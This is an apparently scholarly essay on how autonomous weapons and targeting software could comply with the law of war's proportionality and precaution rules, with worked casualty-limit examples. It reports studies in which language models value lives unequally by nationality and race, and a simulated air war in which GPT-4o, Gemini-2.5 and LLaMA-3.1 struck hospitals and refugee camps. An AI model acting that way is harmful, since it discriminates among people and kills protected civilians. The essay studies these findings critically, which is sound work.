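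Rewording the question can change how strongly a model appears to favor one group over another. The original wording asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without making clear that choosing one group meant letting the other die. A model could take this as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. A critic reran the released code with each option stating who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, which still ranked Americans below the Japanese.

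Other changes to the procedure bring the rates closer to equality. When GPT-4o had a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. The study's first author has said that letting models reason before they answer moves the rates much closer to 1. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model compares outcomes against its own assumptions about the world, so a model that treated cancer as already cured might assign little utility to news of a cure.

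Planning software might have to choose between attacking a launcher from the west, which would kill one Japanese aid worker, and attacking from the east, which would kill three American aid workers. If it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, the three Americans count for 0.3 of a Japanese life, and it recommends the eastern approach. If the ratio is 1.7 to one, they count for about 1.8, and it recommends the western approach, as it would if everyone counted equally. With one aid worker on each side, it recommends killing the American at either ratio. The criticisms greatly reduce the measured bias, but even a small bias always favors the same nationality when the numbers are equal.

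### Newer models and other contexts

Another independent rerun, on newer models, found large gaps by race in most of them, although Grok 4 Fast treated races and sexes almost equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second least, though the two labels describe much the same people. A targeting model this sensitive to labels might weight the same man differently depending on whether a report called him a farmer or a military-age male.

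The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It ranks countries by how much a model trusts them and would welcome their growing influence. A model could distrust a government without valuing its citizens' lives any less, so these rankings cannot be used to weight civilian lives.

The best evidence on stability comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026), which tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. The study told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave it no such task, and let it reason before choosing. The overall order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in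 another, and 3.68 times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (These are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives, so they cannot be compared with the ten-to-one rate.) Rankings of outcomes involving human life were among the least stable.

None of these contexts was military, so the size of the shift in a targeting cell is unknown. A ranking measured using questions without context may still poorly predict what the same model would do when given an operations order.

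Stated values also predict choices only weakly. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models' answers to a values questionnaire correlated at 0.32 with their decisions in realistic scenarios. People did little better, at 0.41. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time. A biased exchange rate is therefore a reason to test a model's targeting recommendations, but it does not show what the model will recommend.

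### Three models in a simulated air war

Drinkall looked at such decisions more directly by having GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose actions in simulated air wars. In each run, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country took up to three actions a turn from a menu of thirty, so a run could include up to 252 actions. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. There were 90 runs, 30 for each model, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

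| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The models differed clearly in how often they struck civilian targets, which is always unlawful, but not in how often they struck dual-use targets, which may be lawful.

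To measure tolerance of civilian deaths, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty figure, modelled on the American cut-off values. Each figure is the average of three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average casualty figure per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If real planning software behaved like this, a test of only its opening recommendations would miss those with the highest casualty figures.

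Regional differences were mostly not statistically significant. In one of the exceptions, Gemini-2.5 struck dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. These results are weak evidence on whether the models assign different values to different nationalities, because the scenarios changed only the name of the region, the countries were anonymous, and each model had just ten runs per region.

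Despite its casualty figures, the experiment is also a limited test of proportionality. Strikes on military targets have no casualty figure, so the models never have to decide whether to hit a launcher with civilians beside it. A railway station has a casualty figure of 30 whether it is empty or full of troops. Drinkall accepts that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that the study did not compare the models with human officers. The experiment used general-purpose models playing whole governments, whereas a fielded munition with a target profile for troop carriers has no option to bomb a hospital. The results are more relevant to planning software, though an army would probably retrain a model before using it for that.

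### What a weapons review can detect

A learned weight that favoured one nationality would be adverse distinction, even if nobody intended it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. If a programmer wrote the weights in a table, a reviewer can see that one nationality counts for less. A language model has no such table, so the reviewer has to infer the weights from its behaviour.

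Small biases are hard to find this way. Suppose a weapon has a casualty limit of 10 and has learned to count members of one group as 0.9 of a person. If everyone near the target belongs to that group, the discount changes the decision only when 11 people are present, because H is then 9.9 instead of 11. With or without the discount, the weapon may strike when 10 people are present and must hold fire when 12 are. A reviewer could run thousands of ordinary cases without noticing the bias.

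Pairwise choices are a more sensitive test, because a reviewer can directly compare two groups of equal size. The reviewer would have to repeat the comparisons in contexts like those in which the software will be used, and again after every update. Drinkall notes that updates and further training change these systems, which undermines the idea of a single assessment before deployment. Reviewers might also examine the model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical tools to predict a model's utilities from this activity, and in larger models the predictions worked almost as well as utilities fitted to the model's answers. But the tools are trained on the same answers, so they could reproduce the same distortions.

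A simpler safeguard is to use the learned model only to identify and count people, and then apply weights set by a person. Bias could still affect the count, for example if the model classified men in one kind of dress as fighters more readily than other men, but a reviewer can check the count against who was actually there.

### Training on officers' judgments

That safeguard also gives up the main attraction of learning, which is that a model might value the last launcher on the front differently from one of fifty. A language model could read the operation plan and the latest reports, and might take account of a ceasefire or a village's only well even if nobody had listed them as inputs. Trhlik and colleagues show that models do respond to context, but that the value they place on a life depends partly on features that should not matter, such as whether they are writing a news article or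 a Reddit post.

Training can change a model's preferences considerably. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,196 pairwise questions to match a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model simulated the votes of six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. An army could replace the simulated citizens with officers and ask them whether particular strikes would be excessive.

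The same amount of data would require 61,176 individual judgments. The 234 officers De Wijze and colleagues surveyed could each judge about 261 strikes, which would be tedious but feasible. The greater obstacle is that the officers did not come close to agreeing on actual cases.

The model can be trained even when officers disagree, because this method teaches it the share of votes and not just the winner. If four of six officers would accept a strike, the model learns about 67 per cent. The army could then permit only strikes that nearly all officers would accept, which fits the reasonable commander test fairly well. But six votes are too few to identify those strikes reliably. If 90 per cent of all officers would accept a strike, six chosen at random would all accept it about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Larger panels and training on many similar cases would help, but officers from one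 army may all be too permissive in the same way.

The examples that the military manuals agree on, such as the fuel tanker in a crowded city, are too extreme for a model to learn much from them about harder cases.

People can agree more easily on how two strikes compare than on whether either one is acceptable. Adding civilians should never make a strike more acceptable, a strike should be less acceptable if the target is one of fifty launchers rather than the last one, and changing the victims' nationality should make no difference. An army could generate thousands of pairs of cases like these for training and testing without first settling how many deaths a launcher justifies.

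But the model would not learn from these comparisons how many deaths to accept. A model that accepted 4 deaths for the last launcher and 1 death for one launcher out of fifty would match every comparison, and so would a model that accepted 400 and 100. The extreme examples might rule out the second model, but they would not help in choosing between limits of 4 and 8.

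## Choosing the least harmful attack

An attack that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful if the attacker could have achieved the same result with less harm to civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I imposes two separate duties to limit this harm. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and tactics, "with a view to avoiding, and in any event to minimizing" incidental harm. When an attacker can choose between several targets that offer "a similar military advantage", Article 57(3) requires them to pick the one whose attack is likely to put civilian lives and property in the least danger.

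Both duties require comparing the harm from attacks that offer roughly the same military advantage. A preference ordering suits these duties much better than it suits the proportionality rule, because nobody has to decide how many deaths destroying a launcher justifies. The attacks being compared also belong to the same battle, so it does not matter that the same number of deaths can be lawful in one battle and excessive in another.

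### Weapons, timing and targets

The duty to choose suitable weapons and tactics covers the timing, place and direction of an attack as well as accurate aim. Quéguiner (2006) gives an example of each in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries when the workers were away. In 1991, the coalition fighting Iraq decided against landing at Kuwait City, partly because urban fighting would have done great harm to civilians. Pilots in the same war were advised to bomb city bridges along their length, so that bombs that missed would probably fall in the river rather than on houses.

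Lawyers disagree about whether attackers must use the most precise weapon they have. Quéguiner argues that states need not buy precision weapons but must use the ones they own whenever practically possible. He acknowledges that most legal writers leave the choice to the attacker. The text supports his view because it expressly covers the "means" of attack, and the word "feasible" already lets an army save scarce missiles for the targets that need them.

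*Out of the Loop* applies similar reasoning to the decision to use an autonomous weapon. If a human-controlled weapon would do less harm to civilians, without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk, the army must not use the autonomous one. A preference ordering in a munition's software cannot make that comparison, because the army has already chosen the munition when the software runs.

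The duties are less certain for states that are not party to the Protocol. In roundtable proceedings published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL 2021), an Israeli military speaker, giving a personal view, said that customary law requires certain precautions but that its exact scope is disputed.

Quéguiner illustrates Article 57(3) with an attack on a telephone network. If cutting transmission lines far from any town would bring an advantage similar to that of bombing the exchange, the attacker must cut the lines. *Out of the Loop* gives the same answer for power lines and electrical substations. These comparisons are easier than a full proportionality assessment because harm common to both options cancels out. If either attack would leave the same hospital without power for the same time, the resulting deaths do not affect which attack is less harmful, but they do affect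 whether either attack is excessive.

Deciding which advantages are similar is difficult, since the enemy might repair a power line in days but need months to replace a substation. Even the direction of attack can change the advantage. Quéguiner notes that bombing a bridge lengthwise tends to damage the middle, which is easier to repair.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, thinks that choosing between targets "inherently requires judgment", and that a weapons review would probably have to test whether an autonomous weapon can do it correctly. He also expects such weapons to help, because they can stay over an area and gather information for longer. Since that information is mostly about harm and the judgment is mostly about military advantage, a commander could judge the advantage and leave the comparison of harm to the weapon. For example, the commander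 could list three points on a power line whose destruction would black out the same headquarters, and the weapon could strike the one with the fewest people nearby.

### Three routes to one launcher

Suppose a weapon can approach a missile launcher from three directions and is equally likely to destroy it from each. The figures are invented. A maiming is a permanent injury, such as the loss of a leg.

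| Route | Expected deaths | Expected maimings | Houses destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| East | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The northern route is worse than both of the others in every column, so any ordering that never ranks more harm above less will rule it out, whatever weights the designers choose.

Choosing between the other two means comparing one death with four maimings. Article 57 lists loss of life, injury and damage but does not rank them. If a maiming counts as a fraction v of a death, H is 1 for the eastern route and 4v for the southern one. The weapon goes south if v is less than a quarter and east if it is more. The law does not set v, and the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* accepts that what these duties mean in practice is often controversial. Reasonable commanders could choose either route, so an army probably complies with any v it can defend.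 Always putting lives before injuries would be hard to defend, because the weapon would go south even if that route maimed four hundred people.

Suppose a fourth route, along a river, would harm nobody but had only a 60 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, compared with 90 per cent for the others. An ordering of harms would always rank the river first. The law does not clearly require the river route, because the anticipated advantage is smaller. But two munitions sent along the river one after the other would have an 84 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.4²), if the crew did not drive away after the first miss. That is close enough to 90 per cent that the attacker may well have to use the river route if the army can spare a second munition.

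*Out of the Loop* explains "feasible" as what is practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. Software that ranks only harms leaves out the military considerations. A commander could supply some of them before launch, for example by having the software treat routes as equal if their chances of success differ by less than ten percentage points.

The attacker's own safety also affects what is feasible. Some lawyers count that safety as part of the military advantage in the proportionality assessment, but *Out of the Loop* considers it only when judging feasibility. A route too dangerous for a pilot may be feasible for a machine. A machine could also hold fire until somebody shoots at it, which would help show who is a fighter. An army that sends a machine may therefore have to take precautions it could not reasonably ask of a crew.

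### Rules that can only forbid

The least harmful attack can still be excessive. If the launcher is a wreck, even the one death on the eastern route is excessive. An army could guard against this with a rule that can stop an attack but not select one.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon of this type. People choose the target, and the weapon aborts the strike if it detects an unexpected Red Cross symbol, protected site or sign of surrender. Galliott and Scholz consider this design less prone to error than Arkin's ethical governor, which has to work out everything that is permissible, including what is proportionate. Their weapon does not select its own targets, but designers could build the same kind of check into one that does.

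The condition for complying with the proportionality rule in this way is simple to state. Let L be the set of attacks that the rule allows, and W the set of attacks that the weapon would carry out. The weapon complies if every attack in W is also in L:

W ⊆ L

Because the rule never requires anyone to attack, W can be much smaller than L. The weapon may forgo any number of lawful strikes as long as it carries out no unlawful ones.

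An absolute bar on all civilian harm meets this condition, because every attack in W then has an expected harm of zero, which cannot be excessive however small the advantage. The bar must cover everything the proportionality rule counts, including injuries, property damage and foreseeable indirect harm such as the loss of clean water. If it covered only deaths, the weapon could destroy one truck by burning down a village whose inhabitants had fled.

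A bar that covers only children does not meet the condition, because a clearly excessive strike on a supply truck with forty adults beside it would be in W but not in L. Adding bars for the elderly or medical staff would still leave other civilians unprotected.

A partial bar can also cause a breach of the duty to minimize harm. In the earlier example with one child on one side of a launcher and three adults on the other, a bar on harming children would lead the weapon to kill the three adults. To avoid this, a weapon whose least harmful route is barred should hold fire rather than move on to the next route.

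### Whether refusal counts as compliance

We have assumed so far that the law governs only what the weapon does. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrast this view with the view that IHL also requires humans to make evaluations and judgments. If it does, W ⊆ L is not enough for compliance.

Holland Michel objects in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that preventing people from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it. If a machine refuses a commander's unlawful order, the commander has done "some third thing", neither following the law nor breaking it.

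This is a serious objection to a commander who sends a weapon into a crowded town and relies on its software to refuse unlawful strikes. It is weaker against one who understands the weapon and deliberately rules out all civilian harm. That commander has decided that no target on this mission is worth a civilian life, which is stricter than the law requires. Jensen would not require the commander to make even this judgment, since he reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that a machine could in principle perform. Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree that people may rely on machines for part of these judgments, but not on how large a part.

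### Lost attacks and human shields

An absolute bar rules out many lawful attacks. Suppose an average of two civilians are within range of the blast, and they come and go independently. The area is then empty about 14 per cent of the time (e⁻²). If conditions change completely every ten minutes, a weapon that checks at that interval will wait just over an hour on average. A loitering munition with enough fuel could wait that long, much as the Allies waited for the factories to empty. But if a family lives next door and stays at home, the wait may never end, and meanwhile the launcher can keep firing, perhaps at the attacker's own towns. The commander may also turn to artillery, which could do more harm than the strike the bar prevented.

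Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider robots that might refuse orders that appear immoral, not just those that appear unlawful. Such refusals would shrink W further, so they could not breach the proportionality rule, but commanders would find it harder to predict when the weapon would work.

An enemy who can predict when a weapon will not attack also knows how to protect a target. Using civilians as human shields is illegal, but the shields do not lose their protection. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, the American manual, as revised in December 2016, does not treat either voluntary or involuntary shields as taking a direct part in hostilities. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare them, and those who fail to may share responsibility for their injuries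 with the party that put them there.

Under an absolute bar on harming civilians, a single civilian is enough to protect a launcher. The enemy can learn this by seeing which launchers survive, without reading the software. If a commander judges each attack, the enemy cannot be sure that one civilian will be enough, because the number of human shields needed depends on how much the commander values the target.

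Islamic State used human shields against American air strikes in Mosul and Manbij, although American commanders could approve strikes that put civilians at risk. The incentive to use human shields therefore exists even without an absolute bar on such strikes, and it is unclear how much a bar would add to it. An army could weaken the incentive by having the weapon report each refusal to a commander, who might then lawfully attack by other means, but this requires a working radio link.

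The enemy could also use dummies in civilian clothes, or paint a red cross on the launcher. Galliott and Scholz call the false symbol perfidy, a form of illegal deception, and suggest checking suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. Their weapon reacts only to protected symbols that planners did not expect, so planners can still approve the strike if they already know the symbol is false.

### Civilians the weapon does not detect

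An absolute bar protects only the civilians whom the weapon detects or whose presence its software predicts. Suppose five civilians are standing in the open near a launcher, and the weapon's sensors detect each of them 90 per cent of the time. A weapon with an absolute bar fires only if it misses all five, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening if the misses are independent. A weapon with a casualty limit of four fires if it misses even one, which happens about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A bar is therefore much less sensitive to independent detection errors. But if the five are in a cellar, the sensors will probably miss all of them, and both weapons will fire.

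A lone civilian is also at greater risk. Suppose half of all launchers have one civilian nearby and the weapon fails to detect that person 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 launchers, it will strike the 50 with nobody nearby and 5 of the others. About 9 per cent of its strikes will therefore endanger a civilian, even though its software recorded an expected harm of zero for each strike.

An army that knows this error rate has to include the risk in its estimate of harm. If each of those 5 strikes kills the civilian, the average is 0.09 deaths per strike, which is probably acceptable for a working launcher but excessive for a wreck. So in practice an absolute bar works like a very low casualty limit, and somebody still has to check that the targets are worth the remaining risk.

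The error rate can also change with conditions. The ICRC expects users to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect a weapon's sensors. It compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate to "blind firing".

Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to stop signs, and an image classifier misclassified every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another team's software, which first located the sign in the picture, recognized the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find the second result somewhat reassuring but call for more research, because similar marks might prevent a weapon from recognizing a red cross that people can still see.

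## Judging proportionality before the weapon is launched

An absolute bar on harming civilians leaves a commander little to weigh, but it rules out many lawful strikes. An army that wants its weapons to attack near civilians must set a civilian casualty limit above zero. The best defence of such a limit is that a commander sets it before launch, after comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and that the weapon only checks whether each strike stays within it.

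Zając accepts that software without a human-level understanding of the world could not judge proportionality, so he asks whether people can make the judgment for the weapon ahead of time. He proposes keeping the weapon away from civilians, setting a limit for one identified target, or setting a "price tag" for each type of military equipment.

### Dividing the work between people and software

Zając describes a proportionality judgment as three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do these tasks at different times. A general, for instance, can rely on an analyst's damage estimate. Zając thinks software can take over the estimate, because predicting the effects of an explosion is a matter of physics, not ethics. People would assess the advantage and set the limit on civilian harm several hours,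 or sometimes days, before the strike.

Physics can predict what a blast will do to a house, but not how many people are inside or who will go without water if a main breaks. For indirect harm, Zając suggests giving the weapon a database of essential infrastructure and restricting strikes nearby. This should work for a city's pumping station, since such sites rarely move, but the database would probably miss a village well that recently became the only source of clean water.

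Military advantage is harder to assess ahead of time, because it depends on what both armies are doing when the weapon strikes. Zając replies that soldiers in battle seldom assess it in full either. A tank crew fires at an enemy tank because it is dangerous, or to leave the enemy with fewer tanks, and trusts its superiors to know how this fits the wider plan. A weapon that applied a superior's valuation would do little worse than the crew, though it might miss that the enemy had stopped fighting, which a crew might notice.

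### Empty areas and identified targets

Where no civilians or civilian objects are at risk, there is no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. Zając says this is true of most naval combat, almost all aerial combat, and some fighting in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. A commander could also mark out an area and a period in which civilians will be absent. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso objects that restricting an autonomous weapon to such situations would make it a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Zając answers that military planners want air and naval supremacy most. The same fighter jet could also fly autonomously where there were no civilians and carry a pilot for complicated ground attacks.

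For a single identified target, a senior commander works out what destroying it would gain and sets a casualty limit. The weapon flies to the target, estimates the harm a strike would cause, and strikes only if the estimate is within the limit. Armed forces already give pilots such instructions, often without explaining why the target matters. Zając argues that if generals can judge the most important targets in advance, colonels and majors can do the same for lesser ones. He adds that wanting the strike to go ahead may lead a pilot to lower the estimate of harm, and that software doesn't have this motive.

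This proposal avoids the main objection to limits for whole classes of target, because the commander judges the value of one particular launcher and knows whether it is the last on the front or one of fifty. But the proposal also avoids much of the problem that autonomous weapons raise. Because a person has already chosen the target, the weapon would arguably not be autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

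The judgment can still go out of date, and Zając says its "expiry date" depends on the target. A rail link that supplies the enemy will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. He therefore wants the weapon to strike within about the time a pilot would take, usually hours and perhaps a day.

### Price tags for types of equipment

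Price tags are for targets that nobody has identified before launch, as were the limits per tank that Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested in *Out of the Loop* ten years earlier. Zając would have commanders revise the price tags every few days.

That interval could be reasonable for a value based only on the minimum advantage of weakening the enemy, which changes slowly enough for the value to last for days. It seems long for a value that can change within an hour. If a commander raises the value because tanks are threatening a particular position, the increase may be out of date before the morning ends.

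Amoroso thinks price tags would trivialize proportionality by making it merely quantitative. Zając compares them with medical triage and with the formulas that set priorities for COVID vaccines. Few people would have wanted a local doctor to set those priorities by intuition. The comparison shows that settling hard choices by a rule made in advance is not inhuman. It is less useful for judging how long a rule stays valid, because the value of destroying a tank can disappear within hours, while the risk that a virus poses to an 80-year-old does not.

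Amoroso also objects that a price tag cannot give some civilians, such as children, more weight than others. Zając rejects all such weights because he thinks that valuing civilians differently is more likely to lead people to regard some of them as targetable than to make anyone more careful. His price tags therefore require counting civilians but not ranking them.

### A tank that matters less by noon

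Suppose a brigade is withdrawing across a bridge while enemy tanks approach. It starts at 6:00 and will finish at noon, when engineers will blow up the bridge and leave the tanks stranded on the far bank. Destroying a tank is always worth 1 point because it weakens the enemy. At dawn it is worth another 3 because it also protects the brigade, and this part shrinks steadily as the troops cross. If p, the number of civilian deaths that one point of advantage can justify, is one half, then

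lawful limit = ½ × (1 + 3 × share of the brigade still to cross)

At dawn the limit is 2, so the commander launches a weapon with a price tag of two civilians per tank.

| Time | Brigade still to cross | Advantage | Lawful limit | Strike expected to kill 2 | Strike expected to kill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | All | 4 | 2 | Lawful | Lawful |
| 8:00 | Two-thirds | 3 | 1.5 | Excessive | Lawful |
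| 10:00 | One-third | 2 | 1 | Excessive | Lawful |
| 12:00 | None | 1 | 0.5 | Excessive | Excessive |

The weapon would carry out every strike in the table, because it still uses the limit set at dawn. These numbers are invented, and the law sets no threshold this exact. Some reasonable commanders might still accept two deaths at 8:00, but far fewer would by noon, when the tank can no longer reach anybody.

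When the commander broke the law depends on what he could have foreseen. He knew the timetable, so he could tell at dawn that a tank would be worth much less by late morning. A limit of 2 for the whole six hours was therefore unlawful from the moment he launched the weapon.

Suppose the withdrawal was expected to last until the next day, but the enemy ordered its tanks to turn back at 9:00. The limit was lawful at dawn because the proportionality rule concerns anticipated advantage. Once the commander learns that the tanks have turned back, he has to change the limit or stop the weapon. If he can do neither because the enemy has jammed the radio, he may not have broken the rule even if a strike at 11:00 kills two people for very little gain. That defence requires that he acted reasonably in sending a weapon he might not be able to recall and in letting it stay active for so long.

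### Shorter missions, smaller areas and new limits

The safest limit for a mission is the lowest one that will be lawful at any time during it. For a six-hour mission over the bridge, that is 0.5 expected civilian deaths, so the weapon would hold fire whenever a strike was expected to kill even one civilian. A limit based only on weakening the enemy would also be 0.5.

Three two-hour missions would allow more lawful strikes. The commander could set limits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the lawful values at the end of each mission. The weapon could carry out strikes expected to kill one civilian until 10:00, and no such strikes after that. Shorter missions therefore prevent excessive strikes while ruling out fewer lawful ones.

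It also reduces the risk from unpredictable events. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that something unexpected removes the tanks' military value, the chance is about 26 per cent over a six-hour mission (1 − 0.95⁶) and 5 per cent over a one-hour mission.

A small area helps because a tank's value depends on where it is. Suppose the weapon also searches a valley from which tanks cannot reach the bridge. Destroying a tank there is worth only 1 point, so a single limit for the whole area would have to be 0.5 even at dawn. If the weapon stays on the road to the bridge, the commander can use the higher figures. It is also easier to find out who lives along one road than in a whole district.

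Restricting the number of strikes reduces the damage if the limit on civilian deaths is wrong, although it does not make the limit more accurate. If an outdated limit allows two civilian deaths per strike, a weapon that can strike once might kill two civilians before anyone reconsiders the limit, while a swarm that can strike ten times might kill twenty.

If the radio works, the commander can send a new limit every hour. The lawful limit in the example falls by a quarter of a death per hour, so the weapon's limit would never exceed it by more than that. Zając points out that short messages may get through even when interference makes remote control impossible. In that case, the weapon could send its estimate of the harm and wait for the commander to decide.

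An army that expects to lose contact with the weapon could load a timetable before launch that lowers the limit on expected civilian harm over time. This would cover the planned withdrawal but not the tanks that turned back. For unexpected changes, the army could program the weapon to reduce its limit to zero after an hour without a message. The weapon would then strike only where its estimate of civilian harm was zero, which is much like the absolute bar.

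### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duties to verify the target and choose suitable weapons apply only to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this duty is not limited to them. The ICRC describes it as a continuing obligation to do everything feasible, and infers that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own.

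An attack that was proportionate at launch can become excessive because the expected harm rises or the military advantage falls. Software can respond to a rise in expected harm, for example by holding fire when a family stops beside the tank and the weapon's estimate of harm goes above the limit. But the weapon can't detect from near the tank that the military advantage has fallen because the brigade has finished crossing a bridge five kilometres away. Somebody therefore has to keep following the battle and be able to stop the weapon.

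For this reason, the ICRC wants the people who use autonomous weapons to be able to monitor them, intervene and switch them off in time. A weapon that does not allow this should destroy or neutralize itself, and have a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the mission's purpose.

Zając sees nothing new in a weapon that acts on outdated instructions because nobody can reach it. The same can happen to a pilot or a submarine crew, and he considers the machine's strike no more criminal than theirs. This argument is convincing when contact fails unexpectedly, but less so when the army chose an autonomous weapon because it expected jamming.

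The ICRC and *Out of the Loop* both say that an army may have to use a human-controlled weapon instead of an autonomous one if that would reduce civilian harm. If the army has two suitable autonomous weapons, it may have to choose the one it can deactivate more quickly. Jamming will sometimes rule out every weapon that a person can supervise. Keeping the mission short may then be the best precaution available. If the risk of excessive harm is still too great, the army has to forgo the attack.

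### Every strike the weapon might make

Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack when a weapon can strike several times, and about when that attack begins. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and strikes a target as an attack, and holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people have to make the legal assessment and can do so only before activation, since the weapon selects its targets afterwards. It finds a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

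The user must therefore be satisfied, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. At the bridge, the commander would have to consider a tank on an empty road at 6:05 and another beside a farmhouse at 11:55. A limit of 2 fails this test because of the farmhouse, but a limit of 0.5 for the whole morning would pass if p and the estimates of harm are right.

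The ICRC asks users to account only for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, so "every possible strike" is not a demand for certainty, which no weapon could meet. Its position is therefore closer to Zając's than it first appears. Both expect a person, rather than the weapon, to judge proportionality before launch.

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and a similar truck may be carrying fleeing families. No value assigned to trucks as a category could solve this problem, because a weapon that hits the wrong truck has attacked a civilian object. Zając's examples are similar to the ICRC's (tanks, artillery and air-defence systems), so they mostly avoid the problem.

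Zając and the ICRC disagree mainly about civilians near the target. Zając would let a weapon strike a tank if the expected civilian harm is within the limit set for tanks, whereas the ICRC's proposed treaty would keep the weapon away from civilians altogether. The ICRC considers this necessary because users cannot assess harm and advantage in specific terms if they don't know what the weapon will strike, where, or when.

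The treaty the ICRC wants would be stricter than the proportionality rule. The ICRC says its proposals build on existing law, but acknowledges that states disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a weapon set to give heavy weight to civilian harm into a village for ten minutes might comply with existing law and still breach the treaty.

### Weapons that target people

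The ICRC also proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, mainly because a person's status can change quickly. A commander who activates a weapon in the morning cannot judge whether a person it detects in the afternoon will be fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. A tank's category does not change over the same period, although destroying it may become less useful.

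IHL also prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of such weapons that cannot recognize people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight may keep striking them until nobody is left. According to the ICRC, using a swarm in this way could violate the prohibition, depending on the circumstances.

The main precedent is the landmine. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and most states banned mines that a person sets off in 1997. Mines designed for vehicles remained lawful. The ICRC thinks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work best if adopted before armies develop them, and points to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as an example of acting early.

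Banning such weapons would not by itself remove the need to weigh harm to people, since civilians may be standing next to a tank. If the treaty also kept the remaining weapons away from civilians, a ranking of civilians would have almost no use. The people still at risk near a target would be wounded or captured soldiers, military doctors and chaplains, and civilians nobody had expected to be there.

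### Holding fire when the law permits a strike

Even a lawful limit removes the chance for human mercy. A pilot may spare two people at a roadside out of pity, although the law would allow the strike. A weapon with a limit of 2 will strike whenever its conditions are met, so the army has in effect ordered a strike that the law only permits.

A merciful commander could choose a lower limit, which would spare more people overall. But that limit would apply equally to every tank and could not account for something nobody had imagined, such as an enemy crew stopping to pull a child out of a flooded ditch. Losing this kind of mercy does not breach the proportionality rule, but it means an army could kill more civilians than before while applying the same legal standard.

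People also err in the other direction. Zając cites work suggesting that commanders overrate the advantage of their own plans and value their soldiers' lives above those of enemy civilians. Whether removing the pilot leads to more or fewer deaths depends on how often pilots show mercy and how often they strike when they should not. Either way, a preset limit builds the commander's bias into the weapon before launch.

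### The draft rules from Geneva

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) worked on a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) allows the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, including "distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack". This repeats the existing duty without explaining how to compare civilian harm with military advantage. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

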